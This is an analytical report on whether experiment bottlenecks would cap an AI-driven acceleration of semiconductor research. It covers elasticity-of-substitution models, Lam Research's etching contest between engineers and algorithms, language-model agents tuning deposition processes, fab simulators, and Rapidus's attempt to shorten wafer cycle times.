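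When ρ is negative, research speed has a ceiling. If K stays at 1 while C grows, C^ρ shrinks towards zero, so I approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.3 and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times today's speed.

This case is the same as Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. At ρ = −1, the function becomes

I = 1 / (α/K + (1−α)/C).

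Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, 30 of which go to a step that nobody can speed up. Making the rest instantaneous leaves 30 seconds, so the program runs 3.3 times as fast. Chip research works the same way if thinking and experiments take turns, but α is then the experiments' share of time, not of money. A team that waits three months for each wafer run and thinks for one month in between has an α of 0.75, and infinitely fast thinking would make its research only a third faster.

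### Where the acceleration ends

A ceiling changes the condition for accelerating progress. In the fixed-share equation, progress accelerates if r(1−α) is above 1, where r is the returns parameter. In the CES function, the cognitive share 1−α is only a starting value. The current share is the percentage by which research input grows when cognitive labour grows by 1%. With K at 1, it is

s = (1−α) × C^ρ / [α + (1−α) × C^ρ].

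If ρ is negative, s falls as C grows. This current share replaces 1−α in the condition for acceleration, which becomes

r × s > 1.

With r = 5.2, the acceleration ends when the cognitive share has fallen from 70% to about 19%. Setting s equal to 1/r and solving for C gives

C^ρ = α / [(1−α)(r−1)] = 0.3 / (0.7 × 4.2) ≈ 0.102.

At ρ = −1, C is therefore 1/0.102, or about 10. At −0.4 it is about 300, and at −0.2 about 90,000.

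| ρ | Ceiling on research speed | Research speed with 100 times the cognitive labour | Growth in cognitive labour at which acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | 10-fold |
| −0.4 | 20 times | 9 times | 300-fold |
| −0.2 | 410 times | 15 times | 90,000-fold |
| 0 | None | 25 times | Never |

Chips keep improving after the acceleration ends, and research keeps getting slightly faster as it approaches the ceiling. But each doubling of cumulative research then takes longer than the one before.

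How soon a company reaches that point depends on how much cognitive labour automation adds at the start. If ρ is −0.4 and the first AI researchers do only as much work as the people they replace, chips could improve 300-fold before the acceleration ended. Forethought expects only about a hundredfold improvement within the current chip paradigm, so physical limits would probably matter first. If automation instead multiplied cognitive labour by 100 straight away, the acceleration would end after chips improved threefold. With that same hundredfold increase, the acceleration would never begin at ρ = −1, while at −0.2 chips could still improve 900-fold. Better AI software would also add cognitive labour, so chips would improve less before the acceleration ended.

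### Estimates from factories, AI companies and research teams

Epoch AI cited a study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval (2014), which estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, corresponding to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch argued that this much complementarity would stop an acceleration driven by AI software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

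Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives computing and labour equal weight (α = 0.5), so a ρ of −0.4 means that AI software could improve at most about six times as fast as today. He has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between 2 and 100 times. He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the value of 0 he assumed in an earlier report was a little too high. He gives a 10–40% chance that better algorithms could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

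The manufacturing estimate is weak evidence about chip research, even though chips are made in factories, because it describes how plants combine workers and machines to make goods, while chip researchers use machines to find things out.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, then compared the ratio of research computing to staff with the ratio of wages to computing prices. As computing became much cheaper relative to staff, the companies shifted strongly towards it, giving an estimated elasticity of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling.

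Counting experiments instead of computing power reversed the result. As AI models grow, a test close to the size of the largest model needs more computing, so the price of such a test has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

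The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research to training computing, 1:3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The estimates would not be biased if the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, but they would be if the true ratio changed over time. The second version is especially vulnerable to this bias, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

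The second definition seems to fit chips better. A process engineer needs wafers run through the new process, and cheap wafers from an old one are a poor substitute. Design costs also roughly double from one leading node to the next, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. This evidence makes it more plausible that thinking and experiments are complements in chip research, but it doesn't provide a value for ρ.

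Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research more generally. People do some tasks, and machines, including AI and laboratory equipment, do others. A parameter θ, which plays the same role as ρ, determines how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. In one example, machines account for a third of research spending and θ is −1. Making the machines infinitely productive then speeds up research by a factor of only 2.25. If AI does half of the machine tasks and only those improve, research speeds up by a factor of 1.44.

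Jones assumes that a laboratory can move money to whatever is still scarce, so these figures are not ceilings for one with a fixed supply of experiments. For a chip company with unlimited thinking and α = 0.3, his formula gives a maximum of 1/0.3², or about 11 times today's speed, compared with 3.3 times when experiments are fixed. Thinking would cost almost nothing, so the company could spend its whole budget on experiments and buy 3.3 times as many. The limit of 3.3 would apply until the tools for those extra experiments arrived and worked.

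Even then, 3.3 times as many experiments might not produce 3.3 times as much progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two research teams can duplicate each other's work, and that a second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. This limit is separate from ρ and would remain even if thinking and experiments were perfect substitutes.

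Jones's evidence for θ comes mainly from a 2019 study he wrote with Ahmadpoor. θ appeared to be negative in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields studied, and was about −1 in the median field. But these estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they are evidence about how colleagues' contributions combine. The trade-off between engineers and wafers could be quite different.

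He also suggests checking, less formally, whether progress exploded when one important research task became vastly easier. In a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. In chip research, computers now do much of the transistor simulation and layout checking, but developing a new node still takes years. However, companies used some of that help to attempt more complicated chips, and human engineers may have been the bottleneck as often as experiments.

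With α = 0.3, a ρ of −1 also implies that an unlimited supply of experiments would make today's engineers only 1.4 times as productive (1/0.7). If the experiments also returned their results immediately, engineers who now wait months for wafers would probably gain more than that. So either ρ is higher than −1, or one number cannot describe the effects of both more thinking and more experiments.

### How to measure the trade-off

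In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the paper. They leave hardware research to future work, but their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is easy to apply to it. The product of three terms must exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI to better technology. In the chip loop, the return to research is r, and the response of research effort to more AI labour is the cognitive share s. AI labour grows in proportion to chip performance, so the third term is 1 and the condition is again r × s > 1.

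This approach doesn't require knowing the whole production function. A company that minimises its costs spends a share s of its budget on thinking, so chip companies' budgets could give early warning of a ceiling. If ρ is negative, the share of spending on wafers and tools should rise as AI labour becomes cheaper, and with r at 5.2 the acceleration ends when that share reaches 81%. The method would fail at a fab that could not buy tools quickly enough, because its spending would understate the value of another experiment.

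Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A chip company could ask the same question about engineers and test wafers.

The answers would give some information about α but very little about ρ. With α = 0.3, doubling cognitive labour multiplies research by 1.62 if ρ is 0, by 1.59 if it is −0.4 and by 1.54 if it is −1, differences too small for any manager to detect. A millionfold increase would multiply research by about 16,000, 20 and 3.3 for the same three values of ρ. Davidson makes a similar objection to economists' estimates, which typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two.

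None of these works estimates ρ for chip research. Even for software, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent model that omits this bottleneck, though it notes that computing for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour.

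### Davidson's arguments applied to chips

Davidson has several reasons for expecting a higher ρ in AI research than in manufacturing. Some are doubts about the estimates, such as poor data and the difficulty of separating cause from coincidence. These doubts apply to chips too, but they make −0.4 less certain without favouring a higher or lower value.

The biggest difference between software and chip research is that progress in software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. When an AI company makes its algorithms twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same computers. The supply of experiments then grows along with AI labour. Doubling both inputs doubles research at any value of ρ, so research would no longer face a fixed ceiling.

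A chip that is twice as fast makes simulations cheaper and lets AI researchers do more analysis, both of which add to C, but it does not make test wafers cheaper. Wafers would not get cheaper until new manufacturing tools arrived, so K would stay roughly fixed over the months in which better chips could multiply AI labour, and the ceilings in the table would apply.

Even in software, a sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that efficient algorithms do not let researchers run more of those. Davidson replies that the world could run fewer and fewer of them over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. Algorithmic progress did not slow down as a result. He also thinks researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use a shrinking share of a company's computing.

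Chip research has small-scale tests too, such as short loops and wafers that carry many different test structures. But some questions need a minimum amount of silicon. Suppose engineers want to check whether a change has lowered defect density from 0.10 to 0.09 per cm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so it would have about 71 defects before the change and 64 after. The count varies randomly by about eight from wafer to wafer, which is enough to hide the difference. To make the difference twice its standard error, the engineers need about 11 wafers of each kind, and more if the defects cluster. Better analysis can reduce that number, for instance by counting only the type of defect that the change should affect, but a tiny piece of a wafer would still have too few defects to show the difference.

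Davidson also points out that economists' estimates measure the effect of having more workers, not better ones. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast.

Smarter chip researchers could raise the ceiling by choosing experiments that teach them more. Each wafer would then yield as much information as several do now, which has the same effect as a larger K. If they only analyse results faster or produce more ideas to test, they add to C, which doesn't raise the ceiling. Completing a node in four learning cycles instead of Chiang's six would make each cycle 1.5 times as useful, so a ceiling of 3.3 would rise to 5. The etching-process contest in the next section gives direct evidence of how many experiments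 better thinking can save.

Reorganising the research is another possibility. Davidson borrows a hypothesis from the economist Chad Jones (not Benjamin Jones) to explain why long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0. The hypothesis is that a company that suddenly has many more workers lacks the machines to employ them well, but in time invents production methods that need fewer machines per worker. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise AI research within days or weeks.

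A chip company could change how it chooses and analyses experiments just as quickly, but replacing the experiments would take longer. Before engineers trust a simulation or a short loop in place of a full run, they have to compare its predictions with full runs, so they would spend several learning cycles validating the new method.

Davidson notes that, in the extreme case, enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and run experiments without any computers. This is possible in principle because a software experiment is itself a calculation. Manufacturing a wafer is a physical process, and a simulation of it is only as accurate as its inputs. Some of those inputs, such as whether a machine has become contaminated, have to come from the fab. A ceiling on the gains from automating research is therefore easier to defend for chips than for software.

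Davidson further argues that researchers need only one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck. Chip researchers also have several routes to better performance, such as improving a design on an existing node. With the central experiment shares from the budget data and a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling is about 200 times today's speed for a designer (α = 0.12) and 14 times for a manufacturer (α = 0.35).

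The easier route may stop producing gains, however. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves one component of a system but not another necessary one, so overall progress is fast at first and then stalls. A component may also be close to its own limit. For example, one that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Designers working on an unchanged process would eventually face both problems, because the process determines how many transistors fit on a chip and how much energy each one uses.

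### The fastest plausible speed

Davidson also estimates ρ by asking how much faster AI software could improve with unlimited, extremely capable researchers and today's computers. These researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He finds a maximum below 10 times today's speed implausible, which rules out a ρ below about −0.3 if α = 0.5. He also doubts that the maximum is below 30 times, so he puts ρ above −0.2.

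For process development, the same method points to a lower value. Going ten times as fast as Chiang's 18-month schedule would mean finishing in less than two months, before even one three-month run was complete. If at least one full run remains necessary, development can go at most six times as fast. With the manufacturer's α of 0.35, a ceiling of 6 implies

ρ = ln(0.35) / ln(6) ≈ −0.6.

This estimate is crude because it treats a minimum waiting time as if it were a limit on the number of experiments, and assumes that each generation brings the same improvement as before. A company that could do far more thinking might aim for a larger improvement in each generation or develop more generations at once. If that doubled the ceiling to 12, ρ would be about −0.4.

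With r at 5.2, the acceleration would end once the manufacturer's cognitive labour had grown roughly 30-fold in the first case and 130-fold in the second. A hundredfold increase at the start of automation would immediately pass the first threshold and come close to the second. But the 5.2 figure covers improvement in chips as a whole, and the returns to process research alone may differ. For a designer with an α of 0.12, even a ρ of −0.6 would allow research to run about 34 times as fast as today.

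## Engineers against algorithms in tuning an etching process

The toolmaker Lam Research tried to measure how many experiments better thinking can save in a contest published in 2023. Engineers and algorithms tuned the same simulated etching step, and whoever spent the least on trials won.

### Why an etching recipe takes many trials

A plasma etcher removes material from the parts of a wafer that the photoresist leaves exposed. The machine feeds gases into a chamber at low pressure, and radio-frequency power breaks them into ions and reactive fragments. Engineers use fluorocarbon gases to make a hole in silicon dioxide. The ions strike the bottom of the hole, and the fragments react with the silicon dioxide to form gases that the machine pumps away. The fluorocarbons also leave a Teflon-like film that protects the sides of the hole and the photoresist on top.

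A recipe is the list of settings for such a step, including pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. Engineers can't find the best value for each setting separately because the settings interact. For instance, more film keeps the hole from widening, but too much stops the etching. Adding oxygen removes film but also attacks the photoresist. Eleven settings with 15 possible values each would allow about 9 trillion recipes.

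Every trial uses a wafer, time on the etcher and time on an electron microscope. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) put the cost of a trial at more than $1,000 and write that engineers typically test only about a hundred recipes. That is very little data for training a machine-learning model.

### How the contest worked

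Players had to etch a hole that started 200 nm wide and was at least 2,000 nm deep. They chose 11 settings and received six measurements of the simulated hole and a picture of its cross-section. To win, they had to bring all six measurements within narrow limits.

Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements. Each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine, however many recipes it contained. These prices came from estimates of actual costs. The score measured only the cost of experiments, leaving out engineers' pay and computing.

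Lam used a simulator because real wafers, etchers and microscopes vary, which would have made the players' results hard to compare. The researchers adjusted the simulator until it qualitatively reproduced data from real etching, and they hid its inner workings from the players.

Six of the players were process engineers with doctorates. Three had more than seven years of experience and three had less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also played, for comparison.

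The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for problems in which every trial is expensive. After each trial, the program updates a statistical model that predicts how untested recipes would perform and how uncertain each prediction is. The most successful of the three algorithms used a Gaussian process, a model which assumes that similar recipes give similar results and is therefore least certain about recipes unlike any it has tried. An algorithm of this kind tests the recipe with the lowest value of

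m(x) − k × s(x),

where m(x) is the predicted distance from the target for recipe x, s(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and k determines how strongly the program favours exploration. Suppose that k is 2. A recipe with a predicted distance of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.2 scores 0.3. The program would try it before a safer recipe with a distance of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.05, which scores 0.4.

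None of the algorithms included any knowledge of plasma, and none could use the pictures. They started with 32 recipes spread across the whole range of settings and then tried one recipe at a time. Because the algorithms are partly random, the researchers ran each one 100 times. To save computing, they stopped runs that had already cost more than the best engineer had spent.

### What the engineers and algorithms spent

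The engineers improved quickly at first and then struggled to satisfy all six requirements at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000.

Algorithms working alone did much worse. The Gaussian process beat the best engineer in 11% of its runs, and the other two did so in at most 2% of theirs. The researchers let one run of another algorithm continue past the cut-off, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

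Kanarik and colleagues then tried combining the best engineer with the algorithms. They gave each algorithm the engineer's results up to one of five handover points, along with a narrower range of settings that the engineer had chosen, and the algorithm made every decision after that. With the earliest handover, all three algorithms still did worse than the engineer in more than half of their runs. The third handover point worked best, and there the Gaussian process reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000. Later handovers cost more because the engineer's additional trials were expensive and did not help the algorithm much.

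The engineers' habits probably explain part of this. In 95% of their recipes they changed only one or two settings at a time, which made the results easier to interpret. The algorithms changed many settings together. Changing one or two settings is a good way to find a promising region, but close to the target the remaining errors depend on several settings at once.

### How many trials better judgement saved

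The dollar figures exaggerate how many wafers the algorithms wasted. Each recipe cost $2,000 when an algorithm submitted one per batch, but $1,250 at the engineers' average of four per batch. If the best engineer's batches were of average size, the $105,000 that engineer spent paid for about 84 recipes in 21 batches. The $52,000 for the engineer and algorithm together would pay for 42 recipes at the engineers' average price or 26 at the algorithm's, so the true number is between the two.

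| Who chose the recipes | Cost to reach the target | Approximate number of recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | More than $33 million | 33,000 |
| One algorithm alone, in a single run | $739,000 | 370–385 |
| The best engineer | $105,000 | 84 |
| The best engineer, then the Gaussian process (median) | $52,000 | 26–42 |

The figure for random choice is very rough because it comes from a single success in 35,000 random recipes, a rate of 0.003%.

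The engineers' judgement clearly replaced nearly all the trials that a blind search would have needed. But chip companies already employ good engineers, so the gain from automation depends on how many further trials AI could save. In the contest, adding the algorithm cut the number of recipes by between half and two thirds, which made each trial two to three times as useful. If AI could do this for every experiment in chip research, experiments would still limit progress, but a ceiling of 3.3 times today's speed would rise to between 7 and 11 times.

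The waiting time may not have fallen. The best engineer needed about 21 rounds of results. If the engineer had spent $10,000 in two batches before the handover, the algorithm's $42,000 would have paid for 21 single trials, making 23 rounds in total. If the engineer had spent $30,000 before the handover, there would have been 17 rounds. An algorithm could save time by submitting larger batches, but it would then choose some recipes before seeing the results of others and would probably use more wafers.

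A rough calculation shows why some trials are hard to avoid. A simple model of how one measurement depends on 11 settings, with curvature and interactions between pairs of settings, has 78 unknown coefficients, so fitting it without prior knowledge takes at least 78 trials. Thinking can reduce the number of trials, because physics and experience with similar processes can supply some of the coefficients, and finding one good recipe doesn't require knowing them all. But Kanarik and colleagues expect that engineers will always need new data near the target, where more complicated interactions become important.

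### How far the result carries over to real chip development

The saving of a half to two thirds depends on one engineer's single attempt, and a second attempt might have cost a very different amount. The simulator also had much less random variation than a laboratory. With noisier measurements, both the engineers and the algorithms would have needed more trials, and it is hard to say which would have been affected more.

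A more important limit is that the contest covered only one step. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, wafers at nodes of 16 nm and below may go through 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps. An etching recipe that meets its own target can still cause problems several steps later. Only longer runs reveal these problems, and the contest included nothing comparable. If tuning individual steps took a third of the time needed to develop a node, doing it twice as fast would shorten development by only a sixth.

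The algorithms, however, were weaker than those available now. They started with no knowledge of physics or chemistry, so they needed an engineer for the early stages. Kanarik and colleagues suggested that algorithms with built-in knowledge could take over sooner. A language model has been trained on textbooks about plasma and deposition, so it might be able to do the engineer's part as well.

### Language-model agents since the contest

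*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested this idea on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Each reaction normally stops once the gas has reacted with the whole surface. The agents, based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, had to find doses just long enough for this to happen in a simple simulated reactor.

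In most versions of the task, the agents needed 10 to 15 trials on average, about as many as human experts use in published work. They asked for several trials at a time, so they often finished in three to six rounds. A little prior knowledge helped a lot. For one process, the o3 agent needed 21 trials on average without hints, but 13 when the prompt said that one of the gases probably had a low vapour pressure.

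However, the task had only two settings, compared with 11 in Lam's contest, and the agents sometimes stopped too early. In 30 of the runs, Yanguas-Gil gave the o3 agent a faulty process in which the film kept growing for as long as the gas flowed, and the agent noticed the fault in only 14. It was more likely to miss the fault when it had not tried long doses, so it had skipped some experiments it needed. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, a 2026 paper, found a similar reliability problem on the same kind of task. The agents almost always reported success, but the doses they chose varied widely even from the same starting point.

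Agents have also worked with real equipment. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models write recipes for a sputtering machine, which deposits thin films by knocking atoms off a solid target. The product was an X-ray mirror with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nm thick. The researchers gave the agent deposition rates from the laboratory's records, having checked that these rates reproduced the thickness of earlier mirrors to within 0.5%.

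The mirror that the agent made from those rates was still 20% off. One round of measurement and correction reduced the error to 2.26%, within the 3% limit that the researchers had set in advance, and a second round reduced it to 0.79%. So the agent needed very few depositions, but it could not have succeeded without them. The researchers had planned to compare the agent's work with a recipe written by a person for the same software, but they never deposited that recipe. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can do the job, but not that it needs fewer trials than an engineer.

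Ordinary Bayesian optimisation has also moved from simulations to real wafers. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), an algorithm tuned a laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. It ran 109 trials on only three wafers, because each trial needed only part of one. The shortage of wafers was no longer the main limit, but the search still took about three weeks. Wafers are harder to save in etching, because a plasma etcher normally applies one recipe to the whole wafer.

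Two other results are less informative about physical experiments. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) claims to find recipes more efficiently than both Lam's method and human engineers, but it measures efficiency in iterations, which may not correspond to the number of wafers used. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language-model agent ten trials to improve the rules for correcting mask patterns. Those trials are runs of a commercial program, so any saving is in computing.

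### Simulators and virtual fabrication

A simulator accurate enough to replace trials would matter more than an algorithm that chooses trials well, because AI researchers could then run as many simulated trials as their computers allowed. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (Jia, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one simulator was from that accuracy by comparing its predictions with real trenches in silicon. The trenches were between 5 and 47 micrometres deep, much larger than any part of a transistor.

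With generic starting values, the simulator got the depth wrong by 82% to 85%. The researchers then adjusted eight of its parameters to match about a dozen real cross-sections for each of two recipes. On cross-sections they had set aside, the error fell to 2.5% for one recipe and 0.8% for the other. A language model helped choose which parameter values to try, so the search found a better fit in the same number of simulation rounds.

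The improvement is impressive for only twelve or thirteen measurements, but the simulator needed a separate adjustment for each recipe. The test cases differed only in the width of the trench and the number of times the etching cycle was repeated, so they did not test whether the simulator could predict the effect of changing the gas flows or the power. An engineer looking for a new recipe needs that prediction, so these results do not yet show that the simulator could replace the trials in a contest like Lam's.

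Virtual fabrication simulates long sequences of manufacturing steps, not just single ones. Lam Research (2026) says its SEMulator3D software can model etching, deposition and lithography through the full manufacturing flow. The contest ran on a modified version of this software. In *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield*, the company also advertises a simulated memory chip as a way to find systematic failures "with less wafer experimentation".

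Applied Materials, another American toolmaker, and Nvidia make similar claims. Nvidia's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* reports that a simulation of electrons in a material, which took five days on 64 processor cores, now takes about two hours on one Nvidia chip. It also reports that simulations of the shapes a process leaves on the wafer run up to 35 times faster.

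These claims come from companies that sell the software or the chips it runs on, and Nvidia's figures measure computing time, not wafers saved. Faster simulation could even increase the number of wafers used, by identifying more materials worth testing. In a convincing test, two similar teams would develop the same real process, one with the software and one without, and the wafers each used would be counted.

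### What simulations still need from wafers

Much of the data that simulators lack concerns surface chemistry. To predict the shape of a hole, a simulator needs to know how likely each kind of fragment is to stick to the surface and how much material each ion removes. These numbers do not follow directly from the machine's settings. Lam's researchers used theory where they could and filled the gaps with published relationships and their own measurements. For a new material, those measurements may not exist yet. Faster calculations of chemical reactions could supply some of the missing numbers, and this is probably where a lot more AI labour would help most. But the calculations would have to cover many reactions at once, and engineers would still check the combined result on a wafer.

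A particular etcher's behaviour is harder to calculate. Two etchers of the same model can give different results, and a single etcher changes as residue builds up inside its chamber, so simulation parameters that fit one etcher may be wrong for another. An AI system could use sensor readings to correct for the drift, but it would have to collect them while the etcher was running.

Rare defects are a different problem, because a simulation contains only the kinds of fault that somebody put in it. If a chip has 100 million transistors per square millimetre and the process causes 0.1 fatal defects per cm², only one transistor in 100 billion has a fatal defect. A simulation could reproduce a transistor's normal behaviour almost perfectly and still miss a particle that occasionally falls from a worn part. Manufacturers find such faults by inspecting wafers. An executive at the memory-chip maker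 Micron told Kumar (2026, *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection*) that machine learning now helps recognise new defect patterns in inspection data.

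## Rapidus and the attempt to get test wafers back sooner

When a simulation cannot settle a question, engineers have to make test wafers, and a full run at the most advanced nodes takes three to six months. Rapidus, a Japanese chip manufacturer founded in 2022 with government backing, is trying to reduce this to weeks.

### Why a full run takes months

Fabs measure their speed in days per mask layer, which is the time it takes to print one mask's pattern and do all the processing for that layer. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a 2017 Semiconductor Engineering article, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days and a best of 0.8. A 28 nm chip had 40 to 50 mask layers, and the article's forecast for a 7 nm chip was 80 to 85, which would lengthen a run from about 40 days to more than 80. Lithography machines had meanwhile sped up from 100 wafers an hour to 275, but the extra layers outweighed the gain.

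An ASML executive told the magazine that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which can replace several ordinary exposures with one, might take at least a month off the 7 nm figure. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days for 2 nm, even with EUV. Ishimaru, who works at Rapidus, wrote in a workshop talk abstract that an advanced wafer takes nearly six months.

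Waiting accounts for the largest part of this time. Wafers travel through the fab in lots, usually of 25. A lithography machine may need only a minute per wafer, but no wafer can move on until the whole lot is finished, which can take 45 minutes. Other machines, such as some furnaces, treat many wafers at once, so a lot may have to wait until enough others arrive to fill the load.

Busy machines add queues. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time a lot spends at a machine is

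T = t / (1 − u),

where t is the processing time and u is the fraction of the time that the machine is busy. A lot spends twice the processing time at a machine that is busy half the time, and ten times the processing time at one that is busy 90% of the time. Real queues are shorter, because several machines usually share one, but the trade-off is the same. In the model, a fab that lowered u from 90% to 50% would get wafers back five times as fast and make 44% fewer of them. Manufacturers accept long waits because they want as many wafers as possible from very expensive equipment, so a company willing to leave equipment idle could buy some of that time back.

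### Priority lots, short loops and parallel variants

Fabs already rush a few urgent lots, known as hot lots. INFICON's *New Metric* describes two kinds. A front-of-the-line lot goes to the head of each queue. For a hand-carry lot, the fab often keeps machines idle so that the lot never waits. Both kinds delay everyone else's wafers, and fabs allow very few hand-carry lots. Because a lot gains time only by overtaking others, priority can speed up one important experiment but not a whole research programme.

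Short loops skip most of the run by processing only the layers a test needs. At 1 to 1.5 days per layer, a ten-layer test takes 10 to 15 days.

Engineers can also reduce the number of cycles by testing more variants in each one. Suppose developing a process involves twelve choices, each between three options, and the best option for each depends on the earlier choices. If engineers settle one choice per cycle, they need twelve cycles and 36 variants. If they test every combination of two choices at a time, they need six cycles of nine variants, or 54 in total. The table also shows what happens if better thinking rules out one of the three options in advance.

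| Number of cycles | Total variants with three options per choice | Total variants with two options per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 24 |
| 6 | 54 | 24 |
| 4 | 108 | 32 |
| 3 | 243 | 48 |
| 1 | 531,441 | 4,096 |

Halving the number of cycles requires few extra wafers, but doing everything in one cycle requires a very large number with two options per choice and an impractical number with three. Good judgement about which options to leave out can save months as well as wafers, because three cycles with two options per choice require fewer variants than six cycles with three. But the example assumes that engineers can list all the options beforehand. When a wafer comes back with an unexpected fault, the next choice only becomes clear then.

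### Processing one wafer at a time

To shorten the run itself, Rapidus is replacing batch tools with machines that process one wafer at a time, so a lot never has to wait for a load to fill. This also makes smaller lots practical. Each wafer can get its own settings at every step, so a lot of 25 could include 25 variants, whereas all the wafers in a furnace load get the same treatment.

The company says this will cut a 2 nm run from 120 days to 50, and to 15 for hot lots. The 50-day target is a 58% reduction, close to the result of a simulation Ishimaru presented, in which single-wafer processing shortened runs by 40% with lots of 25 wafers and by 60% with lots of 13. The simulation comes from a 2000 paper by Atsuyoshi Koike, now Rapidus's chief executive, so it is much older than the process the company is trying to develop.

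If a wafer goes through 1,000 steps in a 15-day run, each step can take only about 22 minutes on average, including transport. A lot of 25 wafers can spend twice that long on a lithography machine alone. The fastest lots would therefore have to be much smaller, and could carry fewer variants.

Single-wafer machines are also more complex and expensive than batch tools, and some process fewer wafers per hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. In a busy fab, the lower throughput could even make runs longer.

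Rapidus also hopes to learn more from each run by feeding data on every wafer into AI models. The analyst firm Futurum Group reports in *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* that Rapidus aims to reach commercial yield 3 to 6 months after a tape-out, compared with about a year elsewhere. The firm adds that the testing now under way will provide actual data on these targets.

### What Rapidus had achieved by late 2026

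Rapidus based its process on 2 nm technology that IBM announced in 2021, so it did not have to invent one. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* reports that more than 150 Rapidus engineers went to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn the technology.

Rapidus's early work in Japan went quickly. The company broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and started its first lot in June 2025, according to Converge Digest. By 10 July, 12 days after that lot started, it had measured working 2 nm transistors. This does not show that Rapidus can complete a full run in 12 days, because it measured individual transistors on test structures, which need much less wiring than a finished chip.

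Rapidus was next supposed to demonstrate working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, by the summer of 2026. Manufacturers like to test new processes on SRAM because its repetitive cells reveal defects and differences between transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the company missed this milestone and is also struggling with dust in its cleanroom. The sources did not say whether single memory cells fail or only large arrays of them, and nobody has publicly established a link between the dust and the memory problem.

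Rapidus still plans to begin mass production in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in March 2028. TSMC's 2 nm process already had a yield above 50% on a 256-megabit SRAM chip in April 2023, and mass production followed about 31 months later. By comparison, Rapidus had at most 16 months left in November 2026 to meet its schedule.

If TSMC spent those 31 months on successive 120-day runs, Rapidus could fit the same number of 50-day runs into 13 months. The schedule is therefore possible in theory, but only if the fast runs work as promised. Rapidus also starts from a worse position than TSMC did. With faster runs, engineers would learn sooner that a change had failed, but they would still have to work out what to try next.

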